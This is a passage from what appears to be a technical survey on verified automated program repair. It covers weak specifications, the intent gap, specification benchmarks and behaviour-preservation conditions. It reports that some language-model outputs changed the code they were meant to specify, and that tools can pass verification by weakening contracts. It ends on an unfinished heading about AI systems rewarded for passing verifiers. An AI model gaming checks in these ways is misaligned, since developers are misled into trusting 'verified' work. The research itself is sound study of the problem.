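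The participants without the model solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. Nobody using the model solved the hardest task. Among people with little programming experience, those with the model did better, but among experienced programmers, those without it did better.

Screen recordings suggest one reason. When AutoProof rejected a plausible but wrong repair from the model, the participant would keep trying variations without understanding the fault. The participants who did best, with a success rate of 91%, gave the model code or verifier output and then decided which of its suggestions to use. A failed proof was apparently most useful to people who could interpret it.

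The study is too small to settle whether language models help, and Huang and colleagues did not run statistical tests. GPT-4o mini is also far weaker than current models. Both groups used AutoProof, so the experiment does not compare proofs with tests. It does show that proof let the researchers judge each repair against the contracts without choosing test cases, which is a practical advantage.

In one of the nine tasks, the contract was wrong. A clock's precondition for setting the hour allowed 24, although another part of the contract required the hour to stay below 24. The right repair was to correct the precondition, but a tool that assumes the specification is correct would not attempt this.

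### Verified repairs that people rejected

*Execution-free program repair* (Huang, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Proof2Fix, which repairs programs without using a language model or running the program. It can change either the code or its contract. When AutoProof fails to verify a routine, Proof2Fix collects ten counterexamples and looks for what they have in common. In one example, a clock's hours should run from 0 to 23, but the code resets the hour only when it equals 24, so the proof fails when the hour is 23. Proof2Fix builds candidate repairs around that condition, including one that resets the hour at 23, and keeps those that remove the failure without causing another.

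Proof2Fix changes a contract by adding a precondition that excludes the failing cases or by weakening the postcondition so that it no longer covers them. To check that the precondition is not impossible to satisfy, Proof2Fix inserts an always-false assertion at the start of the routine. If AutoProof reports no error, no input satisfies the precondition, and Proof2Fix discards the repair.

Huang and colleagues call a repair "valid" if the program verifies, and "proper" if a person also judges that it respects the evident intent of the code. Proof2Fix found a valid repair for 66 of 80 proof failures (82.5%) but a proper one for only 30 (37.5%). For the other 36 failures with valid repairs, people rejected every repair that verified. The rejected repairs included overly restrictive preconditions, postconditions that no longer required anything useful, and a routine that called itself to obtain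 the result it was supposed to compute.

These figures may not carry over to repair by language models. Proof2Fix builds its repairs from simple templates, and it can rewrite contracts, which gives it an easy way to pass verification. The test programs were also small. Only five of the 80 failures came from the classes with real historical bugs, and the tool found a valid repair for four of those and a proper one for two. Even so, the experiment directly measures how often a person would accept a verified repair. Huang and colleagues describe the tool's repairs as guaranteed to be correct, but that is true only relative to the contracts, which the tool may have just weakened.

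### When an incomplete specification is still a gain

The argument for proof over tests depends on the specification, which Wu and colleagues assume to be correct. Amrollahi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that proofs eliminate specification errors. In their view, a model can get an incorrect program past a proof checker only through a flaw in the checker, which is rare, or through a specification that fails to capture the intent. Their remedy is to have human experts review each specification when the benchmark is built. That effort is easier to justify for a benchmark because every later model is tested against the same specifications. A repair tool for ordinary software needs a suitable specification for each program, and often only that program's developers would benefit from the review.

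Defenders of this view reply that an incomplete property is better than none. Dantas and colleagues similarly consider bounded checks a partial but practically valuable guarantee. Whether the defenders are right depends on how the repair tool uses the proof.

If the tool requires a patch to pass both the existing tests and the proof, the proof can only remove candidates. If the proof replaces the tests, it can let through a bad patch that the tests would have stopped. In the earlier division example, "always return 0" passes the proof check, but a single test with x = 50 and y = 100, which expects 50, rejects it.

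Even as an additional check, requiring a proof can reject good patches, either because the property rules out something the developer wants or because the verifier cannot find a proof. General properties, such as never reading outside an array, rarely cause the first problem, since hardly any developer wants a program to make such reads. Failure to find a proof can be a serious problem. In the Verina experiment, requiring a proof would have eliminated about 80% of the programs by Claude Opus 4.6 that had passed the tests.

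Satisfying an incomplete property is also weaker evidence about a patch when the repair tool has searched for patches that satisfy it. For each failure it repaired, Proof2Fix generated an average of 124 candidate patches, about five of which verified. Such a search can favour patches that satisfy the property by dropping other behaviour. The proof can still help a developer who uses it to rule out the original fault and reviews the rest of the patch as carefully as before. It may do more harm than good if the developer reviews less because the patch is "verified".

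## The view that writing down the intent is the real problem

A verifier can reject a bad patch only if the specification rules it out. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft Research, therefore sees the main difficulty as turning an informal wish into a precise statement of what the program should do. He uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. In his view, whether AI makes software more reliable or only more plentiful depends on closing that gap.

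### Lahiri's argument

Programmers have always misunderstood some requests. According to Lahiri, AI makes the problem worse because it produces more code than people can review, and because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests even when it does the wrong thing. A human developer can ask about an ambiguous request or use their knowledge of the project, while a language model relies on patterns in its training data. The user may never look at the code it produces.

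Lahiri wants AI systems to translate requests into formal statements that a machine can check. He describes four levels of these statements, ranging from single tests to complete descriptions of a program. The table applies each level to the earlier percentage function, which should return 100·x/y, or −1 when y is 0.

| Level | Example | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Test | With x = 5 and y = 0, the result is −1 | Run the program on that input |
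| Code contract | A line in the function that reports an error if y is 0 and the result is not −1 | Evaluate the line whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | For all x and y, the result is −1 if y is 0 and 100·x/y otherwise | Prove it for every allowed input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation made for one kind of program | Generate the code from the description |

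3DGen is at the far end of this range. Microsoft Research lists it as a way to generate verified parsers from RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols. A parser reads incoming data and splits it into fields.

Lahiri does not expect every project to go that far. A team can start with tests for the points where a request is ambiguous and write fuller specifications where it needs more reliability. For the percentage function, a single test, the one in the first row, eliminates four of the five patches the verifier accepted earlier and leaves only the one that returns −1. But someone has to know about the −1 convention to write that test.

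Language models can write some of these statements. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models from natural-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. Some of these bugs had been missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers likely rules from a program's runs. The postconditions are useful as an additional check, but they would be weak as the only condition for accepting a patch because they missed seven in eight of the bugs. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the research he surveys, some of it his own, uses benchmark problems and that scaling beyond them is an open challenge.

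### Why a proof cannot close the gap

A proof relates two formal objects, the program and the specification. The developer's intent is not formal, so a prover cannot compare the specification with it. Someone could write the intent down formally and prove that the specification agrees with it, but the new statement would be a second specification, which might also be wrong.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification gap in terms of inputs and outputs. A proof establishes what users want to know only if the specification accepts exactly the input-output pairs they would accept, and nobody has a complete list of those pairs.

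A prover can still help find mistakes in a specification. For example, it can show that no input satisfies the precondition, or that a function returning the empty list satisfies the postcondition. A developer who sees such a result may realise immediately that something is missing. The prover cannot make that judgement, because the same result would be fine for a different program.

Without a complete list of acceptable inputs and outputs, researchers test specifications against samples. Lahiri describes a method that needs only a set of inputs with their correct outputs. The specification should accept each input with its correct output and reject the same input with an altered output. The specification for the shared elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong", fails the second check. For the arrays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the correct result 2, 3, but it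 also accepts an empty list, which reveals the missing requirement.

This check works before any program exists, but the result depends on the choice of examples and alterations. A specification can pass because nobody tried the relevant mistake. The terms also vary between papers. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, while Agarwal and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

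### Asking a person to approve the specification

If the user is the only one who knows the intent, they could approve the specification and leave the rest to the verifier. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, a blog post about programming with a prover, describes such a workflow as two feedback loops. An AI agent writes a specification and a program. A person comments on the specification until it matches what they want, and a prover checks the program until it meets the specification.

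Reading the specification instead of the code is attractive because specifications are usually shorter. However, a short specification can still be hard to judge. The one for shared elements has only two lines, but it uses a one-way arrow where it needs a two-way arrow. Expert reviewers missed this mistake, and automated checks found it. In the same evaluation, the checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones with copy-and-paste errors, all of which human labellers had missed.

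Omissions are especially hard to notice because everything in the specification may be true of the program the reader wants. Both lines of the shared-elements specification, for example, are true of the right program. To see what is missing, a reader has to imagine a wrong program that also satisfies both lines.

People may do better with concrete examples, such as TiCoder's questions about inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also reported a lower mental load with TiCoder, and the tests they approved could be reused to check later versions of the code.

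For the percentage function, suppose one candidate patch returns 0 when y is 0 and another returns −1. A system like TiCoder could ask the developer what the function should return for x = 5 and y = 0, and a developer who had never written down the −1 convention could then supply it. If every candidate returned 0, the system would have no disagreement to ask about. The study was also small, used benchmark problems, and measured how well people judged programs, so it is better evidence for having developers approve examples than for having them approve formal specifications.

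### Specifications that verify and say little

Many verified specifications would need a critical reader. *Spec-Harness*, which Lahiri co-wrote, examines specifications that language models wrote for Java functions. The one for the case-swapping function has a faulty precondition and a weak postcondition. A Java character has 65,536 possible values, but the precondition allows only the 58 from capital A to lowercase z. It excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the function correctly returns unchanged. The specification does not determine the function's result for any input, yet OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts it.

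The specification's precondition should allow more inputs and its postcondition should allow fewer results, but the verifier reports neither problem.

A mutation score is one way to measure what a specification rules out. A tool makes copies of the function, called mutants, each with a small fault, and runs the verifier on every copy. The score is the share of mutants that fail verification. The scores for the case-swapping function, with 33 mutants, were as follows.

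| Specification | Mutants that failed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition "true" | 3 | 0.09 |
| The model's specification | 12 | 0.36 |
| The same without its precondition | 13 | 0.39 |
| An exact postcondition for every branch | 31 | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications sensibly, but their values can mislead. The postcondition "true" cannot detect any wrong result. It scores 0.09 only because OpenJML could not prove a range check in the altered code of some mutants, and every failed verification, including a timeout, counts as a detection. Removing the precondition fixes one of the two defects in the model's specification but adds only one detected mutant, which also fails because of a range check. Even the exact specification cannot score 1, because two mutants behave exactly like the original function.

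The score also covers only specifications that verify. In earlier results on another benchmark, the model CodeLlama-34B had a mutation score of 100% but produced a verified specification for only 0.1% of the tasks.

The researchers tested how common weak specifications are by running three earlier prompting systems, each with six language models, and two older tools, Daikon and Houdini, on 782 Java functions. Together, the five tools produced 14,936 specifications that verified. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6%, possibly including some of the same specifications, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

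With one family of prompts, 2.6% of the verified specifications lacked a postcondition, compared with 33.5% and 35.7% for the other two. This suggests that many empty specifications result from how people ask for them. Only one of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from 2026, so current models may also do better.

Keeping whatever the verifier accepts can favour weak specifications, even without a language model. Houdini generates candidate conditions from templates and deletes every one that the verifier refutes. It had the highest acceptance rate, 94.2% on the smaller of the two benchmarks, but 16.7% of its verified specifications across both benchmarks had no postcondition.

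*Spec-Harness* replaces the single score with four. They measure whether the precondition accepts valid inputs, whether it rejects inputs that make the function fail, whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs, and whether it rejects altered ones. A low score therefore shows which condition to change and whether to loosen or tighten it. When the researchers gave these scores as feedback to the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and to an agent of their own, all three wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests the agents had not seen.

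These tests take their correct outputs from a reference version of each function, which the researchers assume is right. A repair tool, however, starts with a faulty function. If it derived a specification from that function in the same way, the specification could require the faulty behavior, and the verifier would then reject the correct patch.

### From a written problem to a specification

Agarwal and colleagues instead started from descriptions in ordinary language. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and had AI agents write a Verus precondition and postcondition for each. An agent could run the verifier and try its specification on three sample tests, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

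The researchers then tested each specification on hidden examples. On average, a problem had 80 valid and 21 invalid inputs for testing the precondition, and 78 correct and 55 wrong outputs for testing the postcondition. Most of the examples a specification should reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break one another's programs. Verus specifications are logical statements that a computer cannot normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that turns them into executable code. A specification passed only if it classified every example correctly.

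They illustrate the possible errors with the simpler problem of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returning −1 if the number is absent. A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before it wrongly excludes the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. One that does not require sorting wrongly allows 3, 2, 3. A postcondition that always requires a position rejects the correct answer −1 for an absent number. One that accepts any position containing the number allows position 3 for the number 20 in the first list, although 20 first occurs at position 1.

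A verifier can accept a bad patch if the precondition excludes valid inputs or the postcondition allows wrong outputs. It can reject a good patch if the precondition allows invalid inputs or the postcondition excludes correct outputs. For instance, a correct binary search would fail verification if the precondition did not require sorted input.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all the tests on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so on 21.5–25.5%. Many of their specifications did not compile, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus.

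GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications were often too permissive. If the evaluation had checked only whether they accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, the model would have scored about 77% instead of 58%. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro (82% versus 78%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (59% versus 51%). A typical permissive condition replaces the required property with a similar but weaker one. Suppose two numbers must have a greatest common divisor of 1, but the specification checks only that they are not both even. It would accept 3 and 9, whose greatest common divisor is 3.

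A model that writes an incorrect specification may still have understood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written an incorrect specification, all of them problems where each input has a single correct output. The same model wrote correct Python programs for 153 of them (81.8%). Stating precisely what counts as a solution is evidently a different skill from solving the problem, which supports Lahiri's claim that better code generation alone will not remove the gap.

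A model can only partly stand in for the person who approves a specification. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed the tests, it marked 49 (25.7%) as correct. It caught the rest, so the review is worth running, but a specification that passes can still be wrong. A different model might catch errors that GPT-5.3-Codex repeats when it judges its own work.

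The pass rates probably overstate faithfulness, because a specification can pass every hidden test and still be wrong in cases the tests do not cover. Contest problems also state the permitted inputs and required output in unusual detail, so the benchmark measures how well models translate an intent that someone has already written down carefully. An issue report often does not say what behaviour should replace a fault, and better translation cannot supply that missing information. Still, at least one model produced a passing specification for at least 86% of the problems, so models from early 2026 can, between them, do most of the translations.

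### Inferring the intent from the code

When nobody has written the intent down, a model can try to infer it from the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so finding one usually requires knowing the rule.

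The company tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite and 12 from libraries for image and compression formats. Help Net Security reports that the researchers gave the model the unpatched source code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if one of those inputs produced different results in the patched and unpatched versions.

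| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when it received the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution guided by the model | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

Symbolic execution works out which inputs would lead a program down each path, and fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs. The model found the 13 bugs in the symbolic-execution row by reading the source code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them. Once the model had the rule, it could usually find the violation without specialised tools.

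The difference is clearest in the informal proofs, where a model has to decide what "correct" means before it can argue that the code is correct. If it takes the rule from the faulty code, it may prove only that the code does what it already does. The researchers call "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" a continuing challenge. This fits Lahiri's view that the missing specification is the bottleneck, although a supplied rule also hints at where the bug is.

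Models are getting better at inferring the rules. When reviewing code without being given a rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without the source code, the models from Opus 5 onwards recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model in that recall test. Of those nine, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 one and Mythos 5.2 five. Memory alone therefore does not explain the improvement, though Mythos 5.2 did much better on the other 12 bugs, finding ten.

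The runs also produced 316 findings outside the original set that a language model classified as bugs after checking them and removing duplicates. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, which suggests the models often inferred rules that the developers shared.

Still, most of these programs follow widely known rules. PNG images and compressed files have published formats, which a model may have learned from many sources besides the code it is reviewing. By contrast, even a more capable model could not find the earlier payment software's refund rule in source code that did not reflect it. The experiment also had the maintainers' patch as a record of the right behaviour, whereas a repair tool has to produce that patch itself.

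Comments and names provide some of the missing information. Anthropic describes an agent that reads type annotations, documentation strings, function names and comments to infer properties that the code should satisfy. It then writes tests that check each property on many generated inputs. Of the agent's 21 highest-ranked bug reports, the researchers judged 86% valid and said they would report 81% to the developers. Because these figures cover only the top-ranked reports, they do not measure how often the agent's inferences were right overall. The *Spec-Harness* experiment renamed every class and function so that models could not use the names as hints, which left them with less evidence of intent than a repair tool would have on an ordinary project.

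SpecRover, a repair agent presented by Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury in 2024, infers intent before it writes a patch. It starts from an issue report, searches the project for relevant code, and briefly describes in ordinary language what each function it finds should do, given the issue. It then uses these descriptions, along with the code, to write the patch. A separate reviewing agent examines the patch and a test that reproduces the fault, and explains its decision to the developer. On the 2,294 issues in the full SWE-bench benchmark, SpecRover improved on AutoCodeRover, the agent it builds on, by more than 50%.

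Inferred descriptions of intent give the developer something to correct besides the patch. If a description says that a function should return 0 when there is no data, a developer who wants −1 can object. But a description can be wrong, and if the patch and the review both rely on the same wrong description, the patch can pass review and still miss the intent. The descriptions are also informal, so a person or another model would have to translate them into a specification before a verifier could use them.

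### Faults outside the theorem

Even a faithful specification covers only part of the software that runs. A Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, has proofs for its compression and decompression code, including a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. When a researcher attacked the library with a fuzzer and Claude, the verified code held up very well, but two faults appeared in software the proofs didn't cover.

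One fault was in the code that reads the header of a ZIP archive, about which nobody had proved any theorem. The header of a 156-byte file could list several exabytes of compressed data. The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas `unzip` first compares the listed size with the size of the file. The round-trip property does not cover this case because it concerns data that the library itself has compressed. Adding a specification for the header reader, such as a requirement to reject impossible sizes, could have exposed the fault.

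The other fault was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as managing memory. The theorems describe what the library's Lean code computes, assuming the runtime executes it correctly. No change to the specification of compression would have revealed the overflow, and a patch to the library could satisfy every theorem without removing the overflow. The runtime itself had to be repaired, and a developer has since proposed a fix.

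## The view that a repair must also preserve the old behaviour

A repair tool can use the old program as evidence of what the developer wanted, even when nobody has written a faithful specification. On this view, a patch should satisfy the stated property and otherwise give the same results as the old program.

*Program Repair without Regret* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2013) gave the first full treatment of the idea that a repair must also preserve the old behaviour. The title refers to the regret of a user who applies a verified fix and later finds that it broke something nobody had specified or tested. *Cost-Aware Automatic Program Repair* (2013), which also uses formal methods, recognises the same problem and leaves to future work the task of ensuring that a repair does not needlessly restrict correct behaviour.

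### The preservation condition

Let P be the old program and P′ the patched one, and let φ(x, r) mean that the specification accepts the result r for the input x. A patch then has to meet two conditions:

```
for every input x:   φ(x, P′(x))
for every input x:   if φ(x, P(x)), then P′(x) = P(x)
```

A verifier ordinarily proves the first condition. The second, behaviour preservation, uses the old program as part of the specification. A crash never counts as an acceptable result, so the patch can return a new result wherever the old program crashed. In the division example, the second condition rules out "always return 0" but allows every patch that differs from the old function only where y is 0.

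*Syntax-Guided Automated Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (2024) extends the condition to properties that compare several runs of a program, such as the requirement that a secret input not affect the public output. A violation of this requirement involves two runs on different inputs, and neither run is wrong on its own. The paper calls a repair "fully transparent" if it changes results only on inputs that are part of some violation in the old program.

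Von Essen and Jobstmann work with reactive programs, which keep running and respond to a stream of inputs, so they compare whole runs instead of single results. They call a repair exact if the new program keeps every correct run of the old one and all its runs satisfy the specification.

Von Essen and Jobstmann's main example is a crossing with two traffic lights. Each light is red until a sensor detects a car, then turns yellow, green and red again. The specification requires only that the lights are never green at the same time. The program breaks this rule if both lights are red and cars reach both sensors at once. An earlier repair method replaced the condition that lets the first light leave red with `false`. The crossing is then safe, but drivers on the first street wait forever. An exact repair can't do this, because the old program correctly handled a car arriving alone. Their repair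 holds the first light at red only when the second light is also red and has a car waiting.

The repair their tool found differs slightly, because it also holds the first light at red when the second is green and has no car waiting. In the published code, the second light turns red at the next step, so letting the first light change was safe. The tool's repair therefore seems to alter a correct run, unless the model it worked on differs from the published code.

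In another test, the fault was in the arithmetic unit of a processor model. The tool could replace either the faulty instruction or a correct one. Without the preservation condition, it returned repairs that broke the AND instruction, which had worked before. With the condition, it returned a correct repair, but the search took 5 minutes and 7 seconds instead of about half a second. The models were small, and the researchers told the tool where the fault was and which replacements to try.

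### One proof for two versions

A verifier normally takes one program, while the preservation condition concerns two. The usual solution is to join them. The combined program gives both versions the same input, keeps their variables apart, and ends with a claim about both results. Written as a Hoare triple, with primes on the new version's variables, the claim that the versions always agree is

{x = x′} P; P′ {r = r′}.

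Proving claims like this about successive versions of a program is called regression verification. For a repair the claim is too strong, because the patch has to change something, so the postcondition becomes "φ(x, r′), and if φ(x, r) then r = r′". The combined program must also record a crash of the old version as a result, or it would stop before running the new version. Because a Hoare triple covers only runs that terminate, the verifier must prove separately that the patch hasn't introduced an endless loop.

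Von Essen and Jobstmann use the same construction for reactive programs. They run the old program and a candidate patch side by side, with small monitors that track whether the old program has violated its specification, whether the new one satisfies it, and whether the two outputs match. A candidate passes if it satisfies the specification and differs from the old program only on runs the old program got wrong. They could check this with a slightly modified version of an existing model checker, a tool that explores the possible states of a system.

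Proving that two versions agree can be easier than proving that either is correct. For a loop that adds up 1 + 2 + … + n, a proof of correctness needs an invariant that relates the running total to the mathematical sum. A proof that two versions of the loop agree needs only the invariant that their counters and totals match after every pass, so nobody has to specify what the loop computes. If both versions call an unchanged function with the same arguments, and its result depends only on those arguments, the verifier can assume that the results match without examining the function's code. These shortcuts work best for small patches. If a patch reorganises the loop, the passes no longer correspond and someone has to find a more complicated invariant.

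Differential assertion checking is a more limited comparison of two versions, which looks for an input on which the old version passes all its assertions and the new version fails one. This is useful for old code that a verifier cannot prove correct on its own. Suppose a function follows a pointer that its callers never set to null, but nobody has documented this assumption. A verifier checking the function alone would report a possible null pointer, but the comparison would not, because both versions fail when the pointer is null.

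However, the method compares assertions, not results. A patch that deletes a feature along with the assertions inside it introduces no new failures, so it passes. A related definition in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016) has a similar weakness. The paper defines a program's competence domain as the set of inputs it handles correctly, and counts a new program as "more correct" if its domain contains the old one's. The new program can give different answers on the old domain as long as the specification accepts them.

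That freedom makes sense when the specification captures what the developer intended. If a search may return any position where a number occurs, a patch should be able to return the last position even if the old program returned the first. But if the specification requires only that the program never crashes, deleting everything the program does makes it more correct by this definition. The preservation condition is stricter because it was designed for specifications that leave out most of the developer's intent.

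### Proving a repair equivalent to a reference solution

A teacher who sets a programming exercise usually has a correct solution, which can serve as a complete specification. Verifix, by Ahmed and colleagues, repairs a student's program until it provably gives the same output as the teacher's on every input.

One of their examples is a function that should return 1 if a number n is prime and 0 otherwise. The reference solution returns 0 when n is 1, then tries each number from 2 to n − 1 and returns 0 if one divides n. The student's program does not check whether n is 1, and its loop starts at 1, which divides every number. When the program finds a divisor, it leaves the loop and returns 1 instead of 0, so it returns 1 for every positive number.

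Verifix pairs the points where the student's program enters or leaves a function or loop with the corresponding points in the teacher's program, and matches the student's variable `i` with the teacher's `j`. For each stretch of code between two such points, it assumes that the matched variables are equal at the start and uses Z3 to look for a case in which they differ at the end. In the stretch before the loop, Z3 first finds the case n = 1. Verifix tries replacing parts of the student's code with expressions from the teacher's program, and Z3 finds another counterexample, n = 2. The next candidate sets `i` to 2 only if n is not 1, and Z3 finds no counterexample. Once every stretch passes, the programs agree on all inputs.

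Within each stretch, Verifix changes as few of the student's expressions as possible. Preserving the program's correct results is a separate aim, and it needs no extra check because a repaired program equivalent to a correct solution still gives every right answer the student's program gave.

Verifix repaired 58.4% of 341 faulty programs from an introductory course, taking 29.5 seconds on average. Its success rate fell from 92.1% for the simplest exercises to 21.5% for those with arrays. The most common obstacle, in 27.2% of all the programs, was that the student had arranged the functions or loops differently from the teacher. Verifix also approximates floating-point numbers with exact real numbers, so its proofs ignore rounding. This limits the guarantee for the simplest exercises, which were about floating-point numbers.

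Most software has no reference solution. The closest substitute is the old version, but it is wrong on some inputs, and identifying those inputs is difficult.

### Naming the inputs that should not change

In *Poracle* (Ismayilzada, Ur Rahman and colleagues, 2023), the developer takes the test that exposed the fault, replaces its fixed values with variables, and adds a preservation condition, which describes when the old program's output can be trusted. Poracle then generates inputs and runs the old program on each. If the condition holds, it also runs the patched program and rejects the patch if the outputs differ.

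The developer does not have to state the right output for any input, because the old program supplies it. In one example, a test failed because a function for computing probabilities threw an unexpected exception. The function's documentation defines the correct result mathematically, in a form that a computer can't run as a check. The preservation condition was "true", placed so that it applied whenever the old function returned normally. With this condition, Poracle rejected all 15 wrong patches for the bug and accepted the correct one.

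The researchers wrote conditions for 77 real bugs in Java projects, and all of them followed one of four patterns.

| When the developer trusts the old output | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The old program threw no unexpected exception | 29 |
| The input is not one of those that trigger the bug | 20 |
| An assertion already in the test holds | 16 |
| Another implementation of the same function agrees | 12 |

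They then ran Poracle for up to ten minutes on each of 458 patches from earlier repair tools, of which 326 were wrong. It rejected 197 of the wrong patches (60%) and two of the 132 correct ones, which raised the share of correct patches from 29% to half. Using the same input generator to look only for new crashes caught 16% of the wrong patches, so most of the benefit came from the conditions. On the patches they could compare, ODS, a machine-learning classifier, caught a larger share of the wrong ones than Poracle did, but 12% of the patches it rejected were correct.

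In a study of 66 people, participants found the correct patch more often with Poracle than without it, and most preferred using it. These results are encouraging, but the 60% figure depends on conditions the researchers wrote themselves. A developer will miss bad patches if they trust the old output in too few cases, and will reject the correct patch if they trust the old output where the bug occurs.

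Poracle does not prove that a patch preserves the old behaviour, since it only tries inputs until it finds a difference or runs out of time. It also doesn't compare the two versions on inputs where the condition fails, so it accepts a patch whose only change is to replace an unexpected exception with a wrong number.

### What current repair agents check

CodeMender, Google DeepMind's agent for repairing security faults, uses a language model to compare the original and modified code and check whether the change breaks anything (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). In one example, the agent modifies a function, a language-model judge set up to assess "functional equivalence" reports a failure, and the agent corrects its patch. CodeMender can also use differential testing, which runs both versions on the same inputs, and solvers of the kind verifiers rely on. Popa and Flynn present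 these as tools for analysing code and finding the root causes of faults, and describe no proof that the old and new versions are equivalent.

By October 2025 the CodeMender team had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, and human researchers had reviewed every patch before submission. Google opened CodeMender to customers as a preview in July 2026. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), it still uses a language model to judge whether a fix disrupts existing functionality, and developers have to approve each patch.

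A language model can read an unfamiliar project and notice a suspicious change without anyone writing a condition for it. But neither announcement gives an error rate for the model acting as judge. Models make mistakes when reviewing related work, as GPT-5.3-Codex did when reviewing its own specifications for contest problems.

CodeCureAgent (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) relies on tests. It repairs code flagged by a static analyser, a tool that checks code against a set of rules without running it. It accepts a patch if the project still builds, the warning disappears without new ones, and the project's tests pass. Its patches met these requirements for 96.8% of 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. The researchers inspected the results for 291 warnings by hand and found that 89.0% of the fixes passed the checks and 86.3% were correct, so few patches that passed were wrong. However,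 many of the rules concern style or maintainability, and a good patch for such a warning may not need to change what the program does. Tests are likely to be a weaker safeguard when a patch has to change it.

### When the old behaviour should change

A fix for a functional fault has to change some results, and the preservation condition allows this only if the old results violate the specification. SymPy's derangement generator, described earlier, compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original one. This fault produced wrong results but never caused a crash. If the specification required only that the code not crash, every old result would count as right, and the preservation condition would forbid any fix.

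The condition works better with the specification that researchers later wrote for this bug. The old code meets that specification for lists that are already sorted, so a patch has to keep those results. A patch that rejects every candidate would meet the specification alone, but it now fails. For an unsorted list of distinct numbers, however, the old code always accepts at least one wrong candidate. The preservation condition therefore does not constrain a patch's results for those lists, and a patch that returned no derangements for any of them would still pass. The developer would need a fuller specification to exclude it.

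A specification can also accept an old result that nobody wants. Von Essen and Jobstmann tested this with a faulty binary search whose specification required the right answer if the array was sorted. Any result on an unsorted array meets this specification, so an exact repair would have to reproduce whatever the faulty search returned. Their tool found no such repair among the changes it could make. When they required the patch to keep the old result only where the array was sorted and the answer was right, the tool found the correct repair.

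Exact repair can also be impossible for reactive programs, for a different reason. Von Essen and Jobstmann describe a program that copies each request to its output, with a specification that the output must be on at least once. The old program satisfies this only if a request arrives. A request may still come however long the program has waited, so an exact repair has to keep copying, and it fails as the old program did if no request ever comes. They avoid this by preserving only runs in which the output comes on within a fixed number of steps. After that, the new program can turn the output on without a request.

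Both solutions narrow the set of runs to preserve, as Poracle's conditions do, but someone again has to write down part of the intent. Deciding when to trust an old program is still usually less work than specifying every result. Von Essen and Jobstmann also point out that people generally fix bugs one at a time. If the program contains a second fault that the specification does not cover, a patch for the first can reasonably leave it alone, although the program will still be incorrect.

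A requirement to preserve old behaviour can cover too much or too little. Callers of the old program may depend on accidents, such as the order in which a function lists its results. Preservation protects these callers, but it also makes every accident permanent until somebody exempts it. Callers may also depend on things that the condition does not compare. For example, CodeCureAgent handled a warning about a public variable in a Java client library. The appropriate fix was to make the variable private, add methods for reading and changing it, and update every use of it in the project. All the results can stay the same after this fix, but any program outside the project that read the variable directly will no longer compile, and the project's own tests would not reveal this.

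A more practical objection is that preservation is hard to prove. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, and Verifix's success rate fell quickly as programs became more complicated. A repair tool could try to prove preservation first and, if the proof fails, test both versions on generated inputs, as long as it reports to the developer which method it used. A small security patch to a long-established function is a good candidate for proof, since most of the code is identical in both versions.

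When the tool cannot determine whether a change in behaviour is intended, it can show the change to the developer. *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* presents DiffTGen, which generates inputs on which the faulty and patched programs behave differently. It uses these differences to look for wrong patches and can turn them into new test cases. For a repair checked by a verifier, a similar report could list an input with its old and new results. The developer would then judge whether the new result is right, working from a concrete example as with TiCoder's questions. However, a patch may improve thousands of results and worsen a few, and the developer sees only the ones the tool picks.

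## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for passing the verifier

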